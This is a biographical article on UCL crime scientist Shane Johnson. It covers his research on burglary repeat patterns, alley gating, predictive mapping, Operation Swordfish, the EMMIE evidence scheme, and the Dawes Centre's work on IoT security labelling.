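# Shane Johnson: career and work of the crime scientist who directs UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime

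## From psychology at Liverpool to crime science at UCL

Shane D. Johnson is Professor of Future Crimes at University College London (UCL), where he directs the Dawes Centre for Future Crime. He works in crime science, the study of crime events and how to prevent them, which uses methods from any discipline that has useful ones. He studies how new technology, including AI, creates opportunities for offending, and his profile at the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), *Shane Johnson*, lists this interest first. He came to the subject through research on burglary. Early on, he studied terraced houses in Liverpool to test the idea that offending follows opportunity, which he now applies to technology.

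### Degrees and posts at Liverpool

Johnson holds a bachelor's degree, a master's and a doctorate in psychology from the University of Liverpool, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Shane D. Johnson*, which gives no years for the degrees. He then worked at Liverpool as a senior research fellow and later as a lecturer in forensic psychology, according to *Shane Johnson*, a page of the UK's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), which gives no dates for the posts.

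By 1997 Johnson was writing with Kate Bowers and Alex Hirschfield about repeat victimisation, the tendency of people who have already suffered a crime to suffer another. An author note in Bowers and Johnson (2003), *The role of publicity in crime prevention*, lists him as a lecturer in Liverpool's Department of Psychology in December 2003.

That study came out of the Reducing Burglary Initiative, a Home Office programme that began in 1999 and funded 247 local projects in areas with bad burglary problems. Three groups of universities evaluated the early projects, and Bowers and Johnson's job was to devise ways to measure changes in who was burgled and where. For 21 projects in the north of England, they compared the timing of leaflets, press articles and radio interviews with the burglary rate. Changes in publicity predicted changes in burglary, even after accounting for project spending and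 the trend in the wider police area. Across 42 projects, burglary also dropped in the quarter before any work started.

Bowers and Johnson attributed the early drop mainly to offenders who had heard that something was coming. This explanation seems to reflect Johnson's background in psychology, since it means a scheme may work by changing what burglars believe about the risks before anyone has fitted a lock. Evaluators who include that last quarter in the "before" period will set their baseline too low and undercount the burglaries that the scheme prevented.

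### Opportunity and the objection to it

Such projects draw on environmental criminology, which explains crime by the places, times and situations in which it happens. One of its theories is the routine activity approach, which the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979. It holds that a crime needs a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet where no capable guardian is present. For a car to be stolen, for example, someone willing to steal has to come across a car worth taking when nobody is around who might step in. "Routine" refers to the ordinary habits that create these conditions. When more people go out to work, for instance, more houses stand empty in the daytime.

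In British survey data, a car in a public car park was eleven times as likely to be stolen as one left for the same length of time on the owner's drive, and 225 times as likely as one in the owner's garage. Where the owner parks greatly affects the risk of theft, though it has no bearing on the thief's character or upbringing. Ronald Clarke, who helped to develop situational crime prevention at the Home Office from the 1970s, gives these figures in his retrospective *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?* (Clarke, 2012). Situational crime prevention means reducing crime by changing the setting so that offending becomes harder, riskier or less rewarding. For cars, that could mean a steering lock, an attendant at the car park exit, or serial numbers on parts that a thief would otherwise sell.

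Most criminologists of the time thought this missed the point. Edwin Sutherland, often described as the father of the discipline, had written in 1947 that criminology's problem was to explain criminality, and that providing an opportunity was perhaps the least important thing a situation did. When Clarke and his colleagues published *Crime as Opportunity* in 1976, critics accused them of denying the "root causes" of crime, such as maternal deprivation and relative poverty. On this view, a thief produced by those causes would move on to another car if prevented from stealing the first. Criminologists call this displacement, meaning that crime moves to another place, time, target or method after a preventive measure.

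The complaints about root causes and displacement are therefore connected. As Clarke puts it, if opportunity only determines when and where a crime happens, removing the opportunity will only move the crime. If opportunity is one of the causes, removing it should reduce the total, and researchers can check whether it does.

Early evidence on whether thieves switch targets was mixed. England required steering locks only on new cars, and thieves turned to older ones. Germany required them on all cars, and car theft fell and stayed down. A later German case gives clearer evidence. Helmet laws came into force there in 1980 with progressively stricter enforcement, so a thief who rode off without a helmet attracted attention. Motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. Car thefts rose by about 18,000 in the first three years, which looks like some displacement, but by 1986 they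 had fallen back to within about 6,000 of their starting level, and bicycle thefts were lower than at the start. Any lasting increase in car theft was therefore far smaller than the drop of nearly 99,000 motorcycle thefts a year.

Some criminologists object on logical grounds. Every completed theft involved a willing thief, something to steal and no effective guardian, so listing these only describes a theft, and a description cannot be a cause. This seems right, and Clarke admits that he and Felson left the philosophy of causation unresolved when they finally called opportunity a cause in 1998. But the objection is less of a problem for prevention, which rests on the testable claim that changing the setting will reduce crime overall. Johnson's best-documented Liverpool study tested that claim.

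### The alley gates

Many of the Victorian terraces in British industrial cities back on to narrow lanes, which burglars use. In the parts of Liverpool that later received gates, 65% of burglaries were through the rear of the house. The remedy was a lockable gate across each lane, with keys given only to the residents. Planning could start more than a year before a gate went up, because every affected household had to agree and some lanes were public rights of way.

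Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield, in *Closing Off Opportunities for Crime* (2004), evaluated 3,178 of these gates around 106 blocks of housing, using Merseyside Police burglary records from January 1998 to June 2003. The gates were not allocated at random, so the team used a comparison area to estimate what would have happened without them. This area was the rest of the Merseyside police area, excluding a margin around the gated blocks. The team tracked the ratio of burglaries in the gated areas to burglaries in the comparison area. A countywide fall in burglary would lower both numbers and leave the ratio roughly unchanged. The ratio had been stable in the two years before the programme.

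The gates went up at different times over more than three years, so the team set the before and after periods for each block by its own installation date. Using a single start date would have put many months without gates in the "after" period. Their counts cover 3,174 gates.

| How long the gates had been up | Gates | Change in burglary ratio | Burglaries prevented (estimate) | Benefit per £1 spent |
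| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any length of time | 3,174 | −33% | 875 | £0.96 |
| At least 6 months | 2,943 | −31% | 852 | £1.01 |
| At least 12 months | 1,363 | −37% | 727 | £1.86 |

The figures people usually quote, 37% and £1.86, both come from the bottom row. Clarke, for example, applies the £1.86 to all 3,178 gates. The scheme as a whole had not quite paid for itself by June 2003, based on £659 per gate and a Home Office estimate that a burglary costs society £2,300. This counts less against the scheme than it seems to, because the whole cost of a gate comes at the start, its expected life is ten years, and more than half of these had been up for less than one.

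Other crime prevention projects were running on Merseyside at the same time, so the gates may not have caused the fall. To test this, Bowers and colleagues used dose-response analysis, a method from medicine that checks whether more of a treatment goes with more of an effect. Quarter by quarter, the running total of gates, blocks or houses covered accounted for 48 to 55% of the variation in the burglary ratio. But a running total can only go up, so it will correlate with anything else that changes steadily in one direction. When they used the number added in each quarter instead, the figure dropped to between 29 and 37%, a weaker relationship but one that is harder to attribute to a shared trend.

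The burglars' point of entry provides better evidence of the gates' effect. A gate across a back lane should stop people entering from the back, whereas there is no obvious reason why a police crackdown or a change in the local population would affect one side of the house more than the other. Relative to the comparison area, the index of rear-entry burglaries in the gated areas fell from 0.358 to 0.226, and the number of blocks with gates accounted for 62% of its variation over time. The index for front entry rose from 0.182 to 0.244, so some burglars may well have switched to the front door, which is displacement of method. However, the rise did not follow the timing of the gates, and burglary as a whole still fell.

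To see whether burglars had gone elsewhere, the team drew seven rings around the gated areas, each 200 metres wide, and calculated for each a number that Bowers and Johnson had proposed in 2003, the weighted displacement quotient:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A, B and C are the numbers of burglaries in the gated area, the ring and the comparison area, with 0 for before and 1 for after. The numerator is the change in the ring and the denominator is the change in the gated area, both net of the general trend. Suppose the ratio of burglaries in the gated area to those in the comparison area falls from 0.20 to 0.15, and the ring's ratio falls from 0.10 to 0.08. The quotient is −0.02 divided by −0.05, or +0.4, so the ring improved two-fifths as much as the gated area. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefit. When burglary has fallen in the gated area, a negative quotient means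 that it rose in the ring, and −1 means that the rise was as large as the fall.

The quotient for all seven rings combined was +0.13. It was +0.40 in the closest ring and between +0.08 and +0.22 in the next three. In the fifth and sixth rings, roughly 800 metres to 1.2 kilometres out, it was negative, at −0.03 and −0.27, and in the seventh it was about zero. Bowers and colleagues suggested that offenders kept away from the scheme's edges because they did not know exactly where it ended, and that some went a little further, to streets they still knew. They recommended extra protection at that distance in future schemes.

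CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, describes the changes in the rings as statistically significant. The team was more guarded in the paper. They found that burglary changed in line with the installation of gates only in the first and fifth rings, and even there the gates accounted for about 16% of the variation. They found no such link in the sixth ring, which had the largest apparent displacement. They did not test whether burglars had switched to another crime, such as stealing from cars, although they named it as a possibility.

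Other evaluations have had similar results on displacement. Clarke cites a review of 102 studies of situational prevention, of which 68 found no displacement; where it did occur, it was never complete. Clarke is an advocate of this approach, and evaluators cannot check everywhere crime might have moved, but the old prediction that nearly all crime would move elsewhere has proved wrong. Some critics also object that gates shut people out of places they used to walk through, and a fall in burglary does not address that objection.

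Johnson returned to the subject years later in *Gating Alleys to Reduce Crime* (Sidebottom, Tompson and colleagues, 2017), for which he and six co-authors pooled the available evaluations and asked how gates reduce crime. A gate may be hard to climb, or it may prompt residents to watch the lane. The evaluations lacked the information to decide between such explanations, according to *Alley gating*, the College of Policing's research summary for police forces.

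### The move to the Jill Dando Institute

The alley-gating paper lists the address of UCL's Jill Dando Institute of Crime Science in London. The e-mail beside it is Bowers's, so the address places her there but doesn't establish when Johnson moved.

UCL opened the Jill Dando Institute in 2001. It is named after a presenter of *Crimewatch*, the BBC's monthly appeal for help with unsolved crimes, who was shot dead outside her London home in 1999. Her co-presenter, Nick Ross, campaigned for the institute. Its purpose was to apply scientific method to reducing crime, putting prevention ahead of detection and punishment. In a 2005 speech to a policing conference, Ross complained that the police saw their role as picking up the pieces, and said he wanted to "have them help design how the pieces are made". He pointed out that the Metropolitan Police's original 1829 mandate had put prevention first.

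The institute's first director was Gloria Laycock, who had run the Home Office's Crime Prevention Unit. She asked Felson and Clarke for their 1998 paper on opportunity, hoping it would persuade police and local authorities to use situational prevention. She was also the independent assessor of Bowers and Johnson's publicity study. Johnson therefore already shared the institute's way of thinking.

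Crime science differed from most university criminology in what it studied. Criminologists who concentrate on offenders ask why one person turns to crime and a neighbour does not, and look for the answer in childhood, poverty or friends. Crime scientists start from the event, such as a burglary at a particular house, at a particular hour, by a particular route. Part of the case for this approach is practical. Clarke recalls that in 1975 the political scientist James Q. Wilson warned that criminologists who built theories on causes nobody could change would make themselves irrelevant to policy. The drawback is that crime science has comparatively little to offer on why a district produces burglars.

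The event-centred approach also lets people with no background in criminology contribute, since a question about locks or street layouts may need an engineer or a geographer. UCL's Department of Security and Crime Science, where Johnson now works, is part of the university's engineering faculty. He rose to professor at UCL, but neither CREST nor the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the year. He became known for his research on where and when burglary recurs.

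## Forecasting burglary and testing what prevents crime

Burglars often return to a house they have burgled, and they tend to do so soon. Johnson had studied these repeats at Liverpool. By 2004 he and Bowers had found that the risk to surrounding houses also rose for a while. A crime that follows soon after a similar one at a nearby target is called a near repeat. Both researchers arrived at UCL in 2004, according to *Improving police practice and reducing the incidence of crime through mapping*, the university's account of the work for a national assessment of research. They then led a five-year international project on where and when crimes cluster.

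### A test borrowed from medicine

A cluster of burglaries on a map is weak evidence that risk spreads, because some streets always have more burglaries than others. A better test is whether burglaries that are close together in space are also close together in time. Epidemiologists had faced the same problem with disease. In 1964 a researcher named Knox investigated whether childhood leukaemia in north-east England was contagious. If it was, cases near each other should have started around the same date more often than expected by chance.

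The Knox test needs only the place and date of each event. The researcher pairs every burglary with every other one and counts the pairs that fall within, say, 100 metres and 14 days of each other. A computer then keeps the locations fixed, shuffles the dates among them at random and counts again, typically 999 times, to show how many such pairs chance would produce.

In this example with invented numbers, homes on the same street are within 100 metres of each other, and the three streets are far apart.

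| Burglary | Street | Actual day | Day after one shuffle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Elm Street | 1 | 30 |
| B | Elm Street | 5 | 90 |
| C | Elm Street | 60 | 5 |
| D | Oak Street | 30 | 1 |
| E | Oak Street | 36 | 60 |
| F | Ash Street | 90 | 36 |

Six burglaries make 15 pairs. With the actual dates, two pairs (A with B, and D with E) are close in both space and time. After the shuffle, no pairs are, because the burglaries on days 1 and 5 are now on different streets, as are those on days 30 and 36. Of all possible shuffles, 53% give no close pairs, 40% give one and 7% give two. The real count is therefore high, but one shuffle in 15 matches it, and six burglaries are too few to rule out luck.

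Shuffling the dates still leaves Elm Street with three burglaries and keeps busy weeks busy. An excess of close pairs therefore can't come merely from some streets or months having more burglaries than others.

In *Space-Time Patterns of Risk* (2007), Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues applied the test to the Wirral, across the Mersey from Liverpool. Its 2,545 burglaries in a year make about 3.2 million pairs. Of these, 366 pairs at different addresses were within 100 metres and 14 days of each other, compared with a median of 296 across 999 shuffles. The ratio of the two, 1.24, measures the effect size, and no shuffle produced a count as high as the real one.

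The comparison with disease applies only to the pattern of burglaries. The team hypothesised that the same burglar burgles several homes in one area in quick succession.

### How far the risk spreads

In their first Merseyside work, Johnson and Bowers found more pairs of burglaries up to 400 metres and two months apart than chance would produce. Haberman and Ratcliffe, in the journal *Policing*, cited this alongside a result from Queensland, Australia, where the excess extended to 200 metres and two months. The clusters also moved, and Johnson and Bowers (2004) concluded in *The stability of space-time clusters of burglary* that their locations were not predictable over three months or more.

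The 2007 study covered two areas in each of five countries. In all ten areas, the ratio was highest for pairs of burglaries within 100 metres and two weeks of each other. The table lists the approximate limits of the effect in each area.

| Area | Burglaries analysed | Distance | Duration | Homes per km² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wirral, UK | 2,545 | 500 m | 2 weeks | 523 |
| Bournemouth, UK | 1,271 | 300 m | 2 weeks | 1,536 |
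| Palmerston North, New Zealand | 1,507 | 400 m | 2 weeks | 24 |
| Auckland, New Zealand | 3,556 | 200 m | 2 weeks | 494 |
| Canberra, Australia | 4,992 | 1,200 m | 4 weeks | 182 |
| Beenleigh, Australia | 3,082 | 600 m | 2 weeks | 257 |
| Zoetermeer, Netherlands | 951 | 600 m | 2 weeks | 1,286 |
| The Hague, Netherlands | 7,388 | 600 m | 4 weeks | 3,316 |
| Pompano Beach, USA | 974 | 200 m | 2 weeks | 836 |
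| Philadelphia, USA | 8,079 | 200 m | 8 weeks | 1,780 |

Johnson and colleagues had expected the effect to reach further where houses stand further apart. It did in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. But the two Dutch areas had the same reach as each other despite very different housing densities, as did the two American areas. The records were not perfectly comparable, because those from Pompano Beach also included break-ins at businesses and vehicles.

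The effect lasted two weeks in the Wirral, but the earlier figure for Merseyside, which includes the Wirral, was two months. The difference may be partly due to the method. The earlier studies calculated the expected counts with a formula that assumes pairs of burglaries are independent, but they aren't, because each burglary appears in many pairs. Shuffling avoids that assumption. The safest conclusion is that the risk to neighbours is highest in the first fortnight and that how it changes afterwards varies from place to place.

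### Boost, flag and the burglar as forager

Ornstein and Hammond (2017) set out the two usual explanations. The "boost" explanation is that one burglary raises the chance of another nearby. The "flag" explanation is that some homes are riskier than others, perhaps because the back door is hidden from view, and burglars notice this independently.

A temporary flag could explain the Knox results, but a permanent one cannot, because a risky street stays just as risky when the dates of the burglaries are shuffled. If the street lights fail for a month, for example, unconnected burglars may all take advantage, and their burglaries will be close in both space and time.

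Burglars' methods help to distinguish the two. Ornstein and Hammond cite a 2004 finding by Bowers and Johnson that burglaries close in both space and time were more likely to share a point of entry or type of tool than burglaries close only in space, as one would expect if the same people were responsible. Interviews suggest that the same people also commit repeat burglaries at a single address. In 1995 research that Johnson and colleagues cite, 76% of the burglars questioned had gone back to some houses, burgling them between two and five times.

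Johnson's explanation of why burglars would do this comes from ecology. A foraging animal weighs the food it might find against the effort of searching and the risk of being eaten, and Johnson proposed that burglars make a similar trade-off. A burglar who has been inside one house knows the way in, the escape route and probably the layout of the house next door, but knows none of this about a street across town. The knowledge goes out of date as memories fade and residents buy better locks, so the burglar has a reason to return quickly.

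The account also fits where near repeats occur. They are more common where the houses are alike and what a burglar learns in one applies to the next. They are also more common in wealthy areas, while repeat burglaries at the same address are more common in poor ones. Victims with money can secure their homes after a burglary, which may leave their neighbours as easier targets.

With a British Academy grant in 2007 and 2008, Johnson tested the idea using police records of solved burglaries, computer simulations and interviews with offenders. UCL reports that all three supported it. Solved cases may not be typical, though, since a burglar who keeps returning to the same few streets is presumably easier to catch. Ken Pease, who had worked with Johnson on this research, gave a friendly assessment in *Voles don't take taxis* (Pease, 2014). He thought the data had shortcomings but the forager was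 still a useful organising idea for police. As the title suggests, the analogy has limits, because a burglar with transport can leave a depleted patch much more easily than a vole can.

Johnson and others later looked for the same pattern in other offences, which UCL says include attacks with improvised bombs, maritime piracy and riots. With Michael Townsley and Jerry Ratcliffe, he found that insurgent attacks in Iraq also clustered in space and time, although over very different distances and periods from burglary. The method can be useful even where the forager account doesn't apply, because similar patterns can have different causes. The forager account is about one offender using what he learned last time, whereas someone who joins a riot may be following a crowd.

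### Turning the pattern into a forecast

An ordinary hot-spot map shows where crimes have concentrated over some past period. In *Prospective Hot-Spotting*, Bowers, Johnson and Pease (2004) proposed prospective mapping, in which each new burglary raises the estimated risk around it by an amount that shrinks with distance and time. Adding up these contributions gives a map of current risk.

As an invented example, suppose a burglary adds 1 point of risk to its block in the week it happens, and that this falls to 1 ÷ (1 + *w*) after *w* weeks. Block X had three burglaries six weeks ago, each now adding one-seventh of a point, so it scores 0.43. Block Y had one burglary yesterday and scores 1. Y therefore ranks above X on the prospective map, although X would rank first on a map of the past two months' burglaries. A full version also gives each block a share of its neighbours' risk.

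Although it left out some known patterns of repetition, the new method did better in the first comparison than a more sophisticated conventional one. Its advantage was greatest in the two days after a burglary. A larger test followed in the East Midlands, where the team built software called Promap for one police area. *Prospective Crime Mapping in Operational Context, Final Report* (Johnson, Birks and colleagues, 2007) reported that the forecasts identified the locations of 78% of the burglaries in the following seven days, against 51% for maps of past crime. Such percentages rise as the forecaster marks more of the map, but a patrol can cover only so many streets, so a useful map has to capture many burglaries in a small area.

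Police forces took up the idea. From 2010, forecasts guided patrols in Trafford, Greater Manchester, along with other staff who could be on the streets, including police driving instructors and the fire service. UCL credits the scheme with a 38% fall in burglary over two years, or 471 fewer victims. However, UCL gives no comparison area for this figure and was making the case for its own research.

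Bowers and Johnson gave invited talks in January 2007, and researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) later published a forecasting method that built on theirs. The company PredPol grew out of that research. Its algorithm in effect combined flag and boost by adding each location's long-term risk to the temporary rise after a crime. UCL cites reported crime reductions of 14% in areas of Los Angeles and 27% in Santa Cruz.

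### Police records and bias

Critics of predictive policing object that police records show where officers have looked as well as where crime has happened. If officers search more people in one neighbourhood, they find more drugs there. If they then follow a forecast based on those records, they return and find more, and the neighbourhood looks steadily worse than others with just as many drugs.

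This is a serious problem for offences that police discover themselves. It applies much less to burglary, because the victim usually reports it and extra patrols do not add burglaries to the records. But people who distrust the police, or have no insurance claim to make, may not report a burglary at all. A forecast will then understate their risk, which would leave their street with too little protection rather than too many patrols.

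Even when burglary records are accurate, a patrol sent by the software to prevent burglary may stop and search people for other reasons, and those encounters can fall unfairly on some residents. The risk is lower when the same data are used to send someone to help residents secure their homes. In Edmonton, Canada, young volunteers visited burglary victims and their neighbours with advice and security kits.

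London's Metropolitan Police began trying out forecasting in 2013, and by late 2014 it was using three commercial products and its own model across most boroughs. The public record of the trial is the *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial (redacted)*. The redactions make it harder for outsiders to judge whether such systems work or whom they affect.

### Operation Swordfish

Johnson's team and West Midlands Police tested whether one possible response to burglary forecasts could prevent burglaries in Birmingham, from September 2012 to March 2013. They randomly divided the city's 46 police neighbourhoods into treatment and control groups of 23 each, balanced for past burglary rates. This improved on the alley-gate study, which had not used random allocation.

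Each day, software developed at UCL identified the most recently burgled homes in the treatment areas and the four homes on either side of each. Community support officers were to visit all nine households with advice and a small security kit. Victims got a light that imitated a television, timers, door and window chimes, and a sticker with the silhouette of a guard dog. Neighbours got some of these items. The equipment cost about £12 per home.

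After the visit, the 5,140 treated homes were not burgled significantly less often or significantly later than comparable homes in the control areas. The only clear benefit was for neighbours in the less burgled half of the city (p = 0.002, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about twice in a thousand trials). Burglary victims had no significant benefit in either half. Weekly burglary in the treatment areas fell slightly relative to the control areas as more homes were treated, but this result narrowly missed significance in one of the statistical models.

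CrimeSolutions' *Operation Swordfish* rates the programme "Ineffective" on the main comparisons and does not count the result for neighbours in low-crime areas. That rating is reasonable for the programme as police delivered it. There was no clear record of a visit for 259 of the 907 burglaries that should have led to one, and the kit was cheap and depended on residents using it. *Preventing Repeat Victimization* (2012), a review that Johnson co-wrote, had found that earlier schemes to protect victims cut crime by about a sixth, and burglary by up to a fifth. Well-tailored physical security worked best, and advice was less effective.

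Any scheme for neighbours would also have a limited effect, because even a strong statistical pattern can account for only a small share of crime. In the Wirral figures, there were 70 more pairs of burglaries within 100 metres and a fortnight of each other than expected by chance. Even if visits could have prevented a separate burglary for each of those pairs, that would be less than 3% of the year's total. Near repeats over longer distances would add to this, and Birmingham may differ.

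Swordfish provided encouraging evidence that police can tell people about nearby burglaries without making them more fearful. Police often hesitate to do this because they worry about causing alarm. In a survey a year later, 60% of respondents in the treatment areas who knew of a local burglary had received further details about it, compared with 25% in the control areas, and they were no more apprehensive. Only 12% of the households replied, so the evidence is not conclusive.

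### EMMIE

A verdict of "ineffective" does not tell a police commander whether a better kit or a different neighbourhood would change the result. In *Introducing EMMIE*, Johnson, Tilley and Bowers (2015) argued that research on crime prevention had concentrated too much on the average size of the effect. EMMIE is their scheme for rating systematic reviews, which combine all the evaluations of a given measure. The name stands for effect, mechanism, moderators, implementation and economics.

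Their example of a mechanism is CCTV in a car park. Cameras might help police to catch thieves in the act, frighten thieves who notice them, or remind drivers to lock their cars. If nobody ever identifies an offender from the footage, the first explanation cannot be right. Hidden cameras will not remind drivers to lock their cars. A manager deciding where to put the cameras needs to know which of these mechanisms reduces theft. Moderators are the conditions that change the result. In UKRI's *The online tool helping police reduce crime*, Gloria Laycock gives the example of Neighbourhood Watch, which may work in an affluent village and fail in an inner-city area where residents would never phone the police.

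EMMIE scores the quality of a review's evidence from 0 to 4 on each dimension, separately from what the review found. For mechanism, 0 means the reviewers offered no theory of how the measure works, and 4 means they tested one with data collected for the purpose. Johnson and colleagues advised against adding the scores together, because excellent statistics on a measure's effect cannot make up for a lack of information about its cost.

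The scheme is for reviews, but its authors thought it would also suit single studies with slight changes. Swordfish shows what the five headings bring out:

| Dimension | Evidence from Swordfish |
| --- | --- |
| Effect | No significant reduction for treated homes overall |
| Mechanism | Unclear whether the kit or the advice produced the benefit to some neighbours |
| Moderators | Neighbours benefited in low-crime areas but not in high-crime ones |
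| Implementation | No clear record of a visit for 29% of eligible burglaries |
| Economics | About £12 of equipment per home, and £115,000 in total |

The College of Policing uses EMMIE in its online toolkit, where police and local authorities can check the research on a measure before paying for it. When the ratings began, existing reviews tended to score higher on effect than on the other four dimensions. Reviewers can only combine what evaluators have recorded, so better scores depend on people keeping records during a scheme of what they delivered, to whom and at what cost.

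## Directing the Dawes Centre for Future Crime

In 2017 UCL opened the Dawes Centre for Future Crime, with Johnson as its director. The Dawes Trust gave £3.7 million and UCL matched it. The centre's job is to find "pre-emptive solutions" to crime problems that arise from technological and social change, according to the *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, which UCL wrote for a national assessment of research. EMMIE, by contrast, can only rate research on measures already tried against existing crimes.

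Johnson was almost certainly the Dawes Centre's first director, although UCL does not call him that. In its statement, UCL lists successive directors for units that had more than one, such as the Jill Dando Institute, but only Johnson for the Dawes Centre.

The Dawes Trust is a charity created under the will of Christopher John Dawes, who died in 1999. Its object begins with "the fighting of crime including organised crime", according to its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). Russell Webster, who reviewed the trust's work for its trustees, writes in *Charitable trust funding in the justice sector* that it was "instrumental in establishing" the Centre, one of 39 organisations that shared more than £28 million from the trust between 2011 and 2026.

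### The crime harvest

Johnson's case for anticipating crime starts with manufacturers, who gain little by spending money on security because buyers can see a product's price and features but usually can't see how secure it is. The product sells, offenders find the weakness, and a wave of offending follows. Johnson and his co-authors call this a crime harvest, a term they take from Ken Pease. Elgabry, Nesbeth and Johnson wrote in *A systematic review protocol for crime trends facilitated by synthetic biology* (2020) that developers commonly overlook the crime implications of new technology or give them too little attention.

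Their main example is the internet, whose designers did not have security in mind. In a second paper, *A Systematic Review of the Criminogenic Potential of Synthetic Biology* (Elgabry, Nesbeth and Johnson, 2020), the same team says that around half of crime is now committed online.

By the time a remedy arrives, millions of unprotected products may already be in use, like the older cars that England's steering-lock rule did not cover. Some losses are also irreversible, such as the theft of genetic data, because a victim's genome cannot be replaced like a stolen card number.

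Long-range crime forecasts are hard to check. When Johnson's team forecast burglaries in the East Midlands, they could count a week later how many they had predicted correctly. A warning about a crime that may appear in ten years can't be checked that soon, and if the crime never appears, prevention may have worked or the warning may have been wrong. Meanwhile, the warning may frighten people, give offenders ideas or draw money away from tackling the burglaries and frauds that are happening now.

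Elgabry and colleagues accept that biological crime may be rare now, but argue that it could be too severe to ignore. This is a reasonable argument for studying it, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two severe possibilities. Their grading of evidence is more useful. They separate crimes that experts have only imagined from those that researchers have demonstrated in a laboratory and those that offenders have already committed.

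The routine activity approach helps identify which parts of a forecast are testable. Researchers can check today whether a device is a suitable target and whether anything guards it by trying to break in. It is much harder to know whether a motivated offender will ever attack it. A forecast is therefore most useful when the weakness can be demonstrated and the fix is cheap, because the fix is worthwhile even if the predicted crime wave never happens.

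### How the Centre works

The Centre funds four full PhD scholarships a year, as well as projects at UCL and other universities. Its work has involved civil engineers, medical physicists, materials researchers and biochemical engineers. Its deputy director, Lorenzo Pasculli, studies how science and technology interact with the law, according to EIPA's *Lorenzo Pasculli*.

A project often begins with a systematic review. The researchers set their search terms and their rules for including studies before they start, so that they can't pick only the papers that support a hunch. Reviews of this kind usually combine trials of a treatment, where data are plentiful. For a crime that hardly exists yet, a review shows what people have already demonstrated or proposed, and how good the evidence is.

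Horizon scanning is a systematic search, beyond the published research, for early signs of developments that may matter later. Johnson's department holds an annual horizon-scanning poster session with the Home Office. The Centre also runs one- or two-day workshops, known as "sandpits", in which police, companies, charities, officials and academics discuss how offenders might misuse a technology and what research would help. By the end of 2020, the Centre and a cybersecurity institute led by his UCL colleague Madeline Carr had brought about 300 people to these workshops.

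In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. This reduces the influence of whoever would dominate a meeting. However, agreement among experts is not evidence that they are right, particularly if they all read the same papers.

### Connected devices

The Centre's best-documented programme concerns the Internet of Things, everyday objects that connect to the internet, such as cameras, televisions and thermostats. An intruder who gets past a camera's weak password can watch the owner's home. From 2017 to 2019 Johnson and the psychologist John Blythe studied these devices with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), the ministry then responsible for their security. PETRAS, a national research centre on the security of connected devices, part-funded the work.

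The pair first reviewed academic papers and news reports for crimes that people had committed, or plausibly could commit, using insecure devices. They then looked at what a careful shopper could find out. Johnson and Blythe describe in *Cybersecurity Labeling for Consumers* how the team collected the manuals and support pages of 270 devices from 220 manufacturers and compared them with the government's code of practice. Only 20% of the devices came with information about Wi-Fi encryption, and 10% with information about privacy features. No manufacturer stated how long it would supply security updates.

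These figures measure what manufacturers disclose. Some of the devices may have been secure, but buyers had no way to tell, and a company that had spent money on security would have struggled to charge for it.

One remedy is a security label on the box. Blythe and Johnson (2018) reviewed experience with food and energy labels in *Rapid evidence assessment on labelling schemes and implications for consumer IoT security*, which the government published in October that year. Such labels generally influence shoppers or manufacturers, but each type has its own problems. A seal of approval is easy to understand, but people may wrongly assume that any product with a seal is better than any without. Labels that list several facts are the hardest to understand, especially for poorer consumers. Grades from A to G, coloured green to red, tend to have more effect because people know the scale and react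 to it quickly.

Nobody had tested a security label, so Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with about 3,000 people, reported in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*. Each participant made a series of imaginary purchases of a security camera, a smart TV, a smart thermostat and a wearable device. Each time, they chose one of three versions of the product or declined them all. The versions differed in price, in whether the features were standard or premium, and in whether they had a security label. The lowest price was the average in British shops, and the others were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% higher. The camera's price therefore ranged from £99.99 to £139.99.

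The team divided the participants between seven labels, so each person saw only one of them.

| Type of label | Versions tested |
| --- | --- |
| Graded | A, D or G on a green-to-red scale |
| Seal of approval | The existing "Secured by Design" mark, already in use for physical security |
| Informational, good features | Updates until December 2022, no sharing of personal data |
| Informational, good features with icon | The same, plus a security symbol |
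| Informational, bad features | Updates until December 2019, personal data shared with third parties |

This method, a discrete choice experiment, avoids asking people directly what they would pay for security, a question that invites virtuous answers. The researchers work it out from the trade-offs people make. In its simplest form, the analysis gives each option a score:

V = a × label + b × premium features − c × price

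"Label" and "premium features" are 1 if the product has them and 0 if not. The higher an option's score relative to the others, the more often people should choose it, and a computer finds the values of a, b and c that best fit their choices. The amount people will pay for a label is then a ÷ c. With invented numbers, if a is 0.6, b is 0.9 and c is 0.03 per pound, a label is worth £20 to the average buyer and premium features are worth £30, because price rises of that size would cancel their appeal.

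People were significantly more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, except for one label that implied weak security. They would generally pay most for premium features, but with two of the labels they would pay as much for security as for features. Johnson and Blythe later reported that this was true only of the informational type, which is surprising given how poorly people understand such labels on food. Participants' written answers did not suggest that a label would make them think a device was unhackable.

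Two of the seven labels, the G grade and the informational label with bad features, indicated that the device was poor. Yet only one of the seven failed to attract buyers, so at least one of these two apparently made a device more appealing than no label at all. Buyers seem to have made the mistake that the 2018 review had warned about with seals of approval. The experiment's design may have encouraged this, because participants who saw only G grades never saw an A beside one. Shoppers might react quite differently if every product had to carry a grade and they could compare them, but the experiment did not test this.

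The participants were also not spending their own money. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that intentions account for only about a third of behaviour, and they acknowledge the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value privacy but do little to protect it. The sums from such an experiment are therefore probably too high. The preference for detailed labels may not last. *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (Caven, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 500 people who used four label designs. Participants at first expected the denser labels to help them more, but moved towards simpler ones after comparing products.

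In the team's workshops, industry and police representatives pointed out that a device's security, unlike the calories listed on a food label, can change after the label is printed. A device that is secure in January may be insecure in March because someone has found a flaw. The label might therefore have to link to information that can be updated.

### The link to the 2022 Act

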